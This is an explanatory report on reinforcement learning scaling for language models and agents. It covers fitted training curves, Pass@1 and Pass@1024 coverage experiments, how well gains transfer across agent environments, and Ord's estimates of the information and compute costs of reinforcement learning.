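The straight line and the sigmoid both fitted the first 200 updates well. Afterwards, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line. The mixed run began to level off, and the sigmoid tracked it better on two mathematics tests, a planning test and the average of all five tests. Extrapolation was reliable for mathematics up to about twice the compute, but less so for coding and planning. These predictions were harder than those of Khatri and colleagues, who mostly predicted scores on problems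 drawn from the training collection.

The fitted ceilings were far less trustworthy than the short extrapolations. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, the mixed run has a fitted ceiling of 48.5% if the fit measures compute in GPU-hours, but 38.0% if it uses updates. By update 200, the model had improved from 29.4% to 36.7%, which is 38% of the possible gain under the first ceiling and 85% under the second. For the mathematics-only run, the fitted ceiling on the same test was 100%, and by that fit the model was still more than a million GPU-hours from half of the gain. Cheng and colleagues warn that such numbers describe the shape of a curve over a limited range and do not establish where performance will level off.

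They also offer a theory of why both laws work. In a simplified model with one training problem, RL gradually shifts probability from strategies that fail to strategies that succeed. Either law closely approximates the score over a short stretch of that process. This explains the good fits, but it gives no reason to trust either law when extrapolated a hundredfold.

Averaging also contributes to the smoothness, since scores on single tests varied more than the average of the five tests. *EdgeBench* (2026) found a similar effect when agents worked on 134 tasks for 12 hours each, though it measured time spent in the environment instead of RL compute. A log-sigmoid curve fitted the average score closely for all five models, and the error shrank as the average included more tasks.

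The most prominent company result supports the straight line. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), which announced a new model in April, reported log-linear growth on the training data over the course of RL training. This held for both Pass@1, the one-shot success rate, and Pass@16, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. Accuracy also rose smoothly on a held-out set of tasks. The result suggests that RL at a leading laboratory had not visibly levelled off within the range shown. But Meta measured compute in training steps, and the log-linear claim concerns problems the model was practising on, where continued growth is weaker evidence than growth on new problems.

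### The base model and the tasks

Each of these curves is specific to one base model and one set of training problems. Shen and colleagues studied the effect of the base model in chess, where they could control all of the training. They pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games and taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. They then trained the models with RL on chess puzzles, rewarding them only if every move in the solution was correct.

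Models that predicted human moves better before RL also solved more puzzles after it. The rank correlation between the two was 0.93 at low RL compute and 0.99 at high RL compute, where 1 means the rankings match exactly. With more pre-training, each tenfold increase in RL compute also improved performance more. Shen and colleagues then trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematical text and saved 14 versions at points between 10 and 200 billion tokens. The same two patterns appeared, although the model is very small by current standards.

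A better base model can therefore produce a large gain during RL even if the RL method has not changed. Outsiders who see only the finished agent could easily credit the wrong stage of training. A rise in RL's share of compute also does not by itself show that a laboratory has found a better method, because it can be a sensible response to a bigger budget. In the chess experiments, the best share for RL grew with the budget, from about 20% of all compute for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter model.

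The evidence for agents that use tools is more limited but consistent with this. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), success on a trip-planning test rose from 33.1% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 62.8% with a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the same reward. The size of the gain was different with other rewards.

The mix of tasks may matter as much as their number. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026) fitted a scaling law to 849 trained models and tested it on runs with up to 16 times more compute. A formula that included the composition of the training data predicted the scores of these runs with an average error of 0.029, compared with 0.171 for a formula that included only the quantity. This evidence is more about the training data of tool-using agents than about RL in particular, but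 it suggests that a laboratory could change how performance grows with compute by changing the tasks, while keeping the algorithm and amount of data the same.

### Scaling laws from games

The search for RL scaling laws began with games. A game's score is an awkward measure of progress because it may barely change while an agent learns something important, then jump when the agent reaches a new source of points. In 2023 Jacob Hilton, Jie Tang and John Schulman replaced the score with "intrinsic performance", the least compute that any model in a family needs to reach that score. Measured this way, progress followed a power law in model size and in the amount of play. But by definition, the measure could not be used to predict what score a larger run would reach. *Scaling laws for robotics & RL*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects published within hours of their paper, described the choice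 of games as promising but doubted that scaling within a single environment mattered much. Its author wanted to see one agent benefit from training in many environments.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026), a newer study from Google DeepMind, extrapolates furthest of this group. The researchers trained agents on two games, Starpilot and Craftax, with a simple algorithm from 2016. They rated the agents with Elo, the system used for chess players, by comparing their scores on the same set of game levels. Elo rose by about the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute. A law fitted to small runs predicted Elo well at ten times the compute, but the same kind of law predicted the raw game score much less accurately.

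At a hundred times the compute, both agents scored about 80 Elo points below the prediction. On the fitted line, those scores correspond to less than half the compute each agent actually used. Two runs are too few to establish a slowdown, but both shortfalls are what we would expect if performance were approaching a ceiling.

The Craftax agent nevertheless scored 54.0%, against a previous published best of 20.6%. The gain came from using much more compute on a known method, with the agent playing about 34 times as much as the earlier one. The score was slightly below what the researchers' own scaling law predicted, even though it looks like a breakthrough on the leaderboard.

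Craftax also had a stretch in which the smaller of two models became the better choice as compute increased. Agents first learned to fight enemies and later to enter a dungeon, which was worth more points. While learning the second skill they stopped using the first, so they needed less capacity, and the smaller model could play more for the same compute. The larger model later regained its lead. Partly for this reason, Zheng and colleagues doubt that one scaling law can cover every RL environment.

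### What to look for in a training curve

The most informative sign in these experiments would be a ceiling that exceeds the best existing recipe's by clearly more than 0.02 and holds when the run continues well past the fitted range. A fast start is much weaker evidence. The sign could appear before a model's release, but probably not early in training, because the successful predictions of ceilings came from runs that had already made about 90% of their gain.

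Even a real rise in the ceiling might not carry over to other work. The 1,000 validation problems came from the same collection as the training problems. Khatri and colleagues did see gains on outside tests, including the AIME competition, but runs with small batches stopped improving on those tests while their validation scores were still rising.

The tasks were also short: the model wrote one chain of reasoning and one answer, without using tools or reacting to events. Khatri and colleagues leave agents to future work. Agents' performance may be harder to extrapolate, since success on a long task can be very rare at first. In the puzzle experiment by Sun and colleagues, a curve fitted to the long flat stretch could not have predicted the ceiling.

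Outsiders rarely see such curves, and a laboratory that describes a scale-up may have changed several things at once. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, quotes Meta's explanation of an improved coding model that August. Meta had greatly increased training compute on coding tasks and widened the range of training environments at the same time. Without separate curves for the two changes, outsiders cannot tell whether the ceiling rose or the model moved further along the old curve.

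## Training experiments: whether RL teaches new abilities

A training curve shows how often a model succeeds, but not whether RL taught it to solve problems that were beyond it or only made it use an occasional approach more often. In the second case, the base model limits what RL can achieve, and agents would need better pre-training or a different method to go much further.

### What repeated attempts can and cannot show

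To test whether RL teaches new abilities, researchers usually give the base model and the RL-trained model many attempts at the same problems. They then compare the models on Pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, and Pass@N, the share of problems solved at least once in N attempts (also called coverage). A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average will almost always fail on a single attempt, but it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024.

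The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. Its Pass@1 is 5% and its Pass@1024 is practically 100%. After RL, it solves eight of the problems 60% of the time and never solves the other two. Its far greater reliability on those eight raises Pass@1 to 48%, even though it hasn't learned to solve anything new, and Pass@1024 falls to 80%.

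Coverage is an imperfect measure of ability. Wrong reasoning sometimes produces a right answer, and more attempts mean more lucky guesses. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing finds the right answer within 16 attempts 99% of the time. With unlimited attempts, even random text would eventually contain a correct solution. Proving that a model can't solve a problem is also hard. After 1,024 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.29%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

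Pass@N therefore measures whether successes are common enough to appear within a given number of attempts. It can't show whether an ability is new in any deeper sense, but that may not matter much to users, who rarely have a thousand attempts and a reliable way to pick out the correct one.

### Evidence that RL only sharpens the base model

In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues published the best-known evidence for a limit on what RL teaches, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with RL-trained versions on six mathematics tests. The base models were three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The RL-trained models did better on every test when given one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On Minerva,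 a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its RL-trained version.

Coding and visual reasoning showed the same pattern. The coding result matters because a program can hardly pass a full set of unit tests by luck. For mathematics, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models could solve. On one test of school-level mathematics, the base model solved 25 of these hardest problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain much of the base model's success, at least on that test.

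In a separate run, the researchers tracked coverage during training. Single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts steadily fell. Less varied answers explained only part of this drop. When they made the RL-trained model's output as random as the base model's, its coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

Yue and colleagues also argued that the base model could already produce the RL-trained model's solutions, because it assigned them probabilities similar to those of its own more typical answers. They checked this on only two problems, so it is much weaker evidence than the coverage results.

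Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, did widen coverage. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored well above its base model at every number of attempts. So the test can detect wider coverage, which RL did not produce in these runs.

However, sharpening alone could bring a large jump. Yue and colleagues found that models trained with six RL algorithms had one-shot accuracy 43 to 44 points below the base model's Pass@256. A method that closed most of that gap would make the model much more useful without widening its coverage. The six algorithms differed by little more than a point, which suggests that small variations on current methods won't close the gap.

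### Evidence that RL can go further

One objection is that these training runs were too short, and Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would change the result. In *ProRL* (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, Liu, Diao and colleagues reported that longer training can widen coverage. According to Cheng and colleagues, the large gains appeared mostly where the base model's coverage was low to begin with. This is compatible with the earlier findings, because if a base model already solves 98% of a test within 1,024 attempts, RL can add almost nothing to its coverage but can easily reduce it.

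The puzzle experiment by Sun and colleagues also suggests that RL can teach new abilities, since the model learned to solve puzzles that its base model never solved. The model first needed a warm-up phase that gave partial credit, so the outcome depends on how the training is designed as well as how long it lasts.

In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues tested both claims with the same models. They trained Qwen3-14B, the model from their scaling experiments, and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. In this experiment, each model received 200 updates, or about 1.6 million rollouts. They then sampled 1,024 answers to every problem in six tests. Each cell in the table gives the score before and after RL, in per cent.

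| Test | Qwen, Pass@1 | Qwen, Pass@1024 | Gemma, Pass@1 | Gemma, Pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 73.0 → 87.1 | 97.8 → 96.6 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 94.8 → 94.4 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 | 24.4 → 27.8 | 80.0 → 76.7 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 | 18.1 → 20.5 | 66.7 → 60.0 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7 → 25.8 | 63.1 → 63.7 | 23.3 → 21.2 | 55.7 → 54.9 |
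| GPQA Diamond (science) | 36.7 → 46.0 | 100.0 → 97.5 | 39.0 → 38.6 | 97.0 → 97.5 |
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 | 9.1 → 7.3 | 16.0 → 30.0 |

Coverage fell in seven of the twelve comparisons, but most of the changes are too small to mean much. Each AIME test has only 30 questions, and Qwen's coverage changed on two of them in each year. On the 2024 test, the base model solved one of these questions three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once, while the RL-trained model solved neither. Chance could easily produce such a difference. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test, so nearly all of its Pass@1024 could come from guessing.

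BoxNet is the clear exception. The model must plan how to move coloured boxes to their targets, and neither base model solved many of these problems even in 1,024 attempts. After training on mathematics alone, Qwen solved 17 more of the 100 problems at least once. Gemma still solved all 16 that its base model had solved, and it added 14 new ones. On one of the new problems, successes in 1,024 attempts rose from 0 to 749. Even if the base model's true success rate was as high as 0.29%, that is a roughly 250-fold improvement.

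Gemma's one-shot accuracy (Pass@1) on BoxNet nevertheless fell, because the model solved the 16 old problems less often. A developer who looked only at that score would have concluded that the training had made the model worse.

RL can also remove a fairly strong ability. The copy of Qwen that also trained on coding problems raised its one-shot accuracy on CodeContests from 19.7% to 31.6%, but it lost 22 problems the base model could solve and gained only 12. One of the lost problems asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model answered correctly in 375 of 1,024 attempts, in at least one case by sorting the list first. After RL, every program the model wrote was too slow.

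### How choosing differently can look like learning

Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen's solution routes before and after the mathematics training. A route is the main idea of a solution, such as simplifying an equation or searching through every case. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from each version of the model, and another language model sorted the answers by route. RL reduced the average number of routes per question from 3.24 to 2.66.

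Yet 12.7% of the RL-trained model's answers followed a route absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 answers after RL used a faster search. This is some evidence that RL teaches new routes, but 16 answers are a small sample. A route the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in them. A second set of 16 base answers would also contain some routes missing from the first, so some of the 12.7% must be due to chance.

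Cheng and colleagues explain these results with a simplified model of how RL changes an AI system's choices. In this model, the system picks a strategy from a fixed library and then carries it out. RL strengthens the strategies that work on the training problems, and the effect spreads to other problems in proportion to their similarity. If training continues long enough, only the strategies with the most support remain, and they keep the relative frequencies they had in the base model.

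Suppose a base model faces a new problem and picks strategy A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. On similar training problems, B and C always work, but A often fails. RL eventually eliminates A, leaving B at 75% and C at 25%. Success on the new problem then rises from 10% to 25% if only C solves it, but falls from 60% to zero if only A does, even though the training worked as intended.

The same process can widen coverage. If the base model uses the right strategy once in 10,000 attempts, it will probably fail all 1,024 tries. If RL makes that strategy a hundred times as common, the model will almost certainly succeed at least once. This would look like a new ability, although the strategy was already in the library. Wider coverage therefore doesn't prove that RL has added a strategy. But the theory assumes a fixed library, so it can't rule out that RL sometimes adds one. It shows only that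 the observed changes can be explained without new strategies.

It also fits the uneven effects on other kinds of task. After the mathematics training, Qwen improved on 8 of 14 tests outside mathematics and got worse on 6, while Gemma improved on 4 and got worse on 10. In a test that required exact tool calls, Qwen fell from 30.9% to 22.7%, but Gemma rose from 43.3% to 52.6%. In one of its failures, Qwen made the correct call but then invented further steps of the interaction and repeated the call, so the checker marked the answer wrong. Training on the same problems can evidently help one base model and harm another, which makes transfer hard to predict from the training data alone.

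### Why agents may be different

Small changes in an agent's behaviour can greatly change which tasks it can finish, because each task takes many steps. In a hypothetical 100-step task where any uncorrected mistake means failure, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time and corrects no mistakes finishes about once in 38,000 attempts. Even if it made 1,024 attempts, all of them would almost always fail. If RL teaches the agent to notice and repair four out of five mistakes, without improving its first choice at each step, its chance of getting past each step rises to 98% and it finishes 13% of the time.

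Two studies suggest that something like this happens. Both extend Pass@N by also varying the number of interactions allowed in each attempt. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents to search a collection of texts and combine what they found. RL widened coverage on tasks that required several steps to fit together. The improvement came mainly from better reasoning about the search results and much less from better searching.

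*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also found wider coverage. It attributes the gains mostly to keeping long tasks on course and recovering from errors, because the trained agents' single actions were not consistently better. The advantage shrank or reversed when agents had few interactions, which makes sense if recovery is the main skill, since repairing a mistake takes extra steps.

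The limit that Yue and colleagues observed in short-answer problems may therefore not apply to agents. They themselves suggested that RL might do more when a model interacts with an environment over many turns. But although error recovery is a fairly general habit, an agent could learn it in one environment and be unable to use it in another.

### Transfer to unseen environments

Agents learn a great deal in the environments where they train. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGym-RL*, trained Qwen2.5 models on web navigation, search, a crafting game, a simulated grid world and simulated science experiments. The 7-billion-parameter model improved by an average of 34 percentage points. The science score rose from 1.5 to 50.5, but success on realistic websites rose only from just under 10% to 26%. The tests used the same kinds of task as the training, so they don't show how much the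 gains would carry over to other work.

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* by training the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 in one environment at a time and testing them in five. The table shows the percentage-point change in score in the training environment and the average change across the other four.

| Training environment | 3B model, same environment | 3B model, other four | 7B model, same environment | 7B model, other four |
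|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (answering questions by search) | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (crafting game) | +59.4 | -0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (grid world) | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | -3.2 |

Averaged over the rows, the larger model gained 41 points in the environments where it trained and 3.4 points in the others, so about 8% of the improvement carried over. For the smaller model, it was about 7%. Transfer also varied widely between environments. The 7-billion-parameter model's WebShop score rose from 28.6 to 47.1 after training in SearchQA but fell to 10.3 after training in BabyAI. BabyAI was the only one of the five environments that listed the valid actions at every step. An agent that has learned to choose from a list may do badly when it has to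 write its own actions.

The models had much less trouble with harder tasks in the same environment. After training only on easy WebShop tasks, the larger model improved from 17.4 to 77.5 on the hard ones. DeepMind's XLand agents showed the same pattern years earlier.

Each of those agents trained in a single environment, but the case for a breakthrough rests on training in very many. In *SCALER*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) turned programming-contest problems into 2,739 environments, each able to generate endless new puzzles at adjustable difficulty. They trained two small Qwen3 models on 8, 64, 512 or all 2,739 environments and tested them on five outside benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and general reasoning. Both models' average accuracy rose with every increase in the number of environments.

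More variety in the training environments helped only a little. With all 2,739 environments, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 54.3%, compared with 35.9% before RL. On the published chart, less than three points of that 18-point gain came from going beyond eight environments. Training on an ordinary set of 7,500 mathematics problems had already brought the same model to 52.0%. The environments are also puzzles with a single answer, so the results are little evidence of whether an agent trained on thousands of websites and programs could handle an unfamiliar one.

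The properties of training environments may matter more than their number. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), a study from Meta, found two main properties that go with better results in unseen environments: how much information the agent has to process at each step, and how much planning the task requires. Realism was not a main factor. For example, training on Sokoban, a simple puzzle about pushing crates, helped agents more in simulated science experiments than training in a more realistic household simulator did. Just adding more information for the agent to process also made it more robust in other environments.

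How well RL transfers also seems to depend on pre-training. According to the survey *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), RL on mathematics, code and science transfers well, probably because pre-training covers those subjects heavily, while RL on abstract logic puzzles transfers very little. Broad transfer may therefore be easiest to achieve where the base model already knows a lot, which is also where it is hardest to show that RL taught anything new.

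### The sign to watch for

The most convincing sign of a breakthrough would be an experiment in which gains on unseen kinds of task keep growing as training becomes more varied. Developers would have to hold the base model and total RL compute fixed to isolate the effect of variety, and train on, for example, 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of environment. The test environments would need different rules and ways of acting from the training environments, unlike the test games in XLand. If the share of the training improvement that carries over to the test environments rose from under a tenth to around a half, agents would be gaining the kind of general skill that Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, has predicted. None of these experiments has produced a result close to that.

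A second useful sign would be wider coverage on tasks the base model almost always fails, particularly if one-shot accuracy also rises. This has happened on one planning test, BoxNet, so it would have to appear across many unrelated tasks to suggest a larger jump. Researchers can look for it in open models whose developers publish both the base and RL-trained versions, but usually not in the leading closed models.

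## Cost and information estimates: how far more compute can go

Scaling up RL is unlikely to produce a breakthrough if each step costs ten times as much as the last and brings the same modest gain. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues that companies are close to that point because RL gives a model very little information to learn from and its benefits grow slowly with compute. In his view, the gains of 2024 and 2025 were cheap only because companies had spent almost nothing on RL before.

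### How much information a reward provides

Ord makes the argument about information in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). In pre-training, a model sees the correct token immediately after each prediction. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, so each correct token revealed can provide at most about 16 bits of information, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question with even odds. A model that has already learned a lot can predict much of the text, so Ord estimates the actual figure at about 3 bits per token for most of training. As a check, he divides GPT-4's estimated storage capacity of 3 × 10^13 bits by its estimated 10^13 training tokens, which also gives 3 bits per token.

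With a pass/fail reward, RL provides at most one bit per rollout, however long the rollout is. The first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each AIME problem, and the May 2025 version used about 23,000. At 10,000 tokens per rollout, the reward provides no more than 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than pre-training. The gap is wider for agents. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, allowed OpenAI's o3 about 16 million tokens per task, and Ord guesses around a million of them were output. One bit per million tokens is three million times less than pre-training provides.

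Even one bit is the best case. If a model almost always fails, another failure is no surprise and provides little information. For a success rate p, the average information from a pass/fail check is

H(p) = -p log2(p) - (1 - p) log2(1 - p)

If only one answer is correct, a model shown that answer, as in pre-training, would gain -log2(p) bits. The table compares the two.

| Success rate | Bits from a pass/fail result | Bits from seeing the answer |
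|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 10.0 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 6.6 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| 99% | 0.081 | 0.014 |

RL compares well when the success rate is above 50%, but a model learning a hard skill may spend most of its training far below that. If performance follows a power law, raising the success rate from 0.1% to 1% takes about as much compute as raising it from 1% to 10%, and feedback is poor throughout both. It is poorest when every attempt in a group fails. Better pre-training, longer thinking and a good ordering of tasks all help RL partly because they bring success rates closer to the middle of the table. Feedback becomes scarce again near 99%, which is a problem for developers who want very reliable agents.

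Ord notes that these numbers are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that it may learn much less in either kind of training. The bits also differ in value, since knowing whether a program works is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a stranger's comment on a website. His main prediction is that RL will keep producing deep skill in the areas that companies train, but fewer of the unplanned abilities that appeared in GPT-3 and GPT-4. This fits the single-environment experiments of Xi and colleagues, in which less than a tenth of the improvement carried over to other environments.

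The information gap does not explain why RL's benefits would grow slowly with compute. Commenters on Ord's work pointed out that a constant gap multiplies the compute needed for every level of performance by the same factor, so a tenfold increase in compute still brings the same gain. The gap would have to widen during training to make performance grow more slowly with compute.

Longer rollouts could have that effect. In DeepSeek's run, the average answer grew fairly steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over roughly 8,000 updates. If length grows in proportion to the number of updates, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many updates. That alone would halve the slope on a chart with a logarithmic compute axis. Developers could reduce this effect somewhat by controlling rollout length, though long tasks will always need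 fairly long rollouts.

### What the o1 and o3 charts show

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord uses OpenAI's charts to estimate how steeply accuracy rises with RL compute. At the launch of o1, OpenAI plotted accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition separately against RL compute and inference compute. Accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with roughly 100 times more inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with the same increase in RL compute. The RL line is about half as steep, so Ord concludes that RL compute would have to grow 10,000-fold to raise accuracy from 20% to 80%.

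OpenAI's chart for o3 supports this. Accuracy on another version of the AIME rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold across o1 and o3. If we take the endpoints literally, a 60-point gain needs about 4,300 times more RL compute on the first chart and 7,400 times more on the second. Ord's figure is therefore rounded up but is the right order of magnitude for this one test.

The same slopes imply that 10 times more RL compute raises scores about as much as 3 times more inference compute. OpenAI used ten times as much RL compute to train o3 as o1, and o3 reached the same scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 needed about a third of o3's tokens on a test of software repair and on GPQA Diamond. That would be consistent with another tenfold increase in RL compute, but OpenAI has not published GPT-5's RL compute, and a better base model could have produced the same saving.

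Ord also argues that most of RL's benefit comes from letting a model make good use of longer answers. On his reading, Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, improved a little at the same answer length and much more by writing answers about 30 times longer. Epoch AI attributed the same model's gains about equally to training and longer thinking, so the exact split is uncertain. The split matters because a company pays for training once but for longer answers every time someone uses the model.

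### Why the next tenfold increase costs more

Scaling up RL added little to total training compute as long as RL was a tiny part of it. Suppose pre-training uses 1 unit of compute and RL uses r. The total is 1 + r, and ten times as much RL raises it to 1 + 10r. The total therefore grows by a factor of (1 + 10r)/(1 + r), which depends on the initial size of r.

| RL compute relative to pre-training | Total before | Total after 10x more RL | Increase in total |
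|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.09x |
| 10% | 1.10 | 2.00 | 1.8x |
| 100% | 2.00 | 11.00 | 5.5x |
| 1,000% | 11.00 | 101.00 | 9.2x |

On Ord's slope, the increase in each row brings the same improvement, but the first adds 9% to total training compute and the third multiplies it by 5.5. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, showed a chart in which RL compute was about as large as pre-training compute. If the chart is accurate, xAI had already reached the third row.

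The table counts arithmetic operations, but RL probably costs more per operation than pre-training because its rollouts leave much of a chip's capacity idle. Epoch AI's cost estimates assume that RL uses 5–20% of that capacity, compared with 15–35% for pre-training. At the midpoints of these ranges, RL is twice as expensive per operation. The step in the third row would then be an increase in cost from 3 units to 21, or sevenfold.

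### Deriving the millionfold figure

Ord estimates that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to bring a gain the size of a GPT generation, such as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Each generation used about 100 times more pre-training compute than the last. Two earlier studies, one of them on board games, estimated that matching the gain from 100 times more training takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. The OpenAI charts suggest that RL compute must grow by twice as many factors of ten as inference compute for the same gain, which means six factors of ten instead of three, or 1,000,000 times more.

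The 100x per generation is the firmest input. The exchange rate between training and inference is a guess when applied to reasoning models, because the studies behind it appeared in 2021 and 2023, before such models existed. The factor of two comes mainly from one mathematics competition and one company. Ord himself calls the result an educated guess. Small errors matter a great deal because the inputs multiply in the exponent:

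log10(RL increase) = 2 × 1.5 × 2 = 6

If RL and inference were equally efficient, the last factor would be 1 and the answer would be 1,000x. One commenter guessed that the last two factors together come to between 1.5 and 2, rather than Ord's 3, which would give an answer between 1,000x and 10,000x.

A millionfold increase in compute from Grok 4's level would be physically unrealistic. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips, and Ord calculates that the larger run would need a million new data centres of that size and five years of the world's electricity. A thousandfold increase is still enormous, but at the recent growth rate of about 4x a year in total training compute, it would take five years, compared with ten for a millionfold increase.

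By the same estimate, if a millionfold increase in RL compute is worth 100x in pre-training compute, a tenfold increase is worth about 2.2x. That equals 3.4 months of overall progress at 15x a year. Another hundredfold increase in RL compute, which Ord thought in November 2025 might still be possible, would bring just under seven months of progress, before counting any benefit from longer answers. That would be more likely to sustain the trend than break it.

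### Where the estimate is weakest

The most detailed reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), accepts that longer answers account for much of RL's benefit. It treats the 10,000x figure with caution because the evidence is a few points on charts whose compute axis had no numbers. OpenAI later published a version of the o1 charts with relative numbers, which confirmed the hundredfold range, so this objection is only partly right. The small number of points and the reliance on one kind of test remain serious problems.

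Better algorithms could steepen the slope. Epoch AI cites a published comparison in which ScaleRL, the recipe of Khatri and colleagues, had more than twice the slope of GRPO. Doubling the slope on OpenAI's charts would make RL as efficient as inference and cut the millionfold figure to a thousandfold. But the comparison used far less compute than o1 and o3, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how OpenAI's method compared with GRPO. If it was already better than GRPO, the charts already include part of that improvement.

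OpenAI also had little reason to economise on RL compute while it was a small part of the budget. According to the reply, efficiency has probably improved considerably since o3, largely because training tasks are better and more varied. Commenters on Ord's essay argued that while RL was cheap, companies could scale compute much faster than they could collect good tasks, so models may have trained too long on too few of them. If so, the old slope partly reflects a shortage of tasks and should improve as spending on tasks catches up.

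An exchange rate between RL and inference can also hide the most valuable effect of RL. Epoch AI notes that RL makes some tasks possible, including many of METR's, that the earlier model could not complete with any amount of inference. The AIME charts are therefore limited evidence about agents, because the base model behind o1 could already solve some AIME problems.

Denser feedback would weaken the information argument. A score for partial success can provide more than one bit, although Ord doubts that a model could learn more than a few useful bits from it. Checks at intermediate stages of a long task would provide several bits per rollout and show where the attempt went wrong. Partial credit helped in Sun and colleagues' puzzle experiments, though not on every puzzle family.

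Distillation could remove the one-bit limit from part of the process. A company would let its best model think for a long time, keep the solutions that pass a check, and train its next model to imitate them. The next model then gets feedback on every token, and it may learn to reach the same answers with less thinking. This can reduce the amount of RL a model needs. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning first learned from reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, and its RL stage then took only 90 updates. Epoch AI estimates that this stage used less than 0.01% as much compute as pre-training. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and its RL stage used less than 1%.

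Both of those models were trained to imitate one that had already been through RL. They are good evidence that followers can catch up cheaply, but much weaker evidence that a leading company can use its own model's reasoning to move ahead. For that, the cycle would have to keep producing improvements without a stronger model to imitate.

### How long high inference costs last

Even if new abilities keep requiring long answers, those answers may get cheaper. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% accuracy in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, or fivefold at an annual rate. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a fixed level of capability generally falls 5–10x a year.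 At 10x a year, a task that costs $50,000 when an agent first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

The decline comes from cheaper chips, more efficient software, smaller models trained on the output of larger ones, and models that reason more concisely. It may slow down because a model below some minimum size probably can't be a good general agent, however it is trained. Heavily distilled models also tend to do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use, so prices based on benchmark performance may exaggerate the decline.

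This reply addresses the cost of using an existing ability well, but it is weaker against Ord's argument about reaching the next one. Each new ability is still expensive when it first appears, and the developer has to pay for millions of long rollouts to train it. Falling inference costs also reduce the cost of training, because rollouts are a form of inference. A saving of 5–10x a year would matter as much to RL as the growth in compute, provided it applies to the newest models as well as to copies of older ones.

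### Whether RL has caught up with pre-training

In May 2025 Epoch AI forecast that RL would soon reach the scale of the largest training runs, perhaps within a year. RL compute had grown tenfold in the four months between o1 and o3. If it kept growing tenfold every few months, it would soon use up the available computers, and its growth would then slow to that of total training compute, which is 4x a year.

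The starting level of RL compute was uncertain, but by the essay's estimate, the RL stage of DeepSeek-R1 used about 6 × 10^23 arithmetic operations and cost around $1 million, about 20% of the cost of pre-training its base model. The largest training runs of the time used over 10^26 operations, at least 170 times as many. If RL compute grew tenfold every three to five months, it would close that gap in seven to eleven months.

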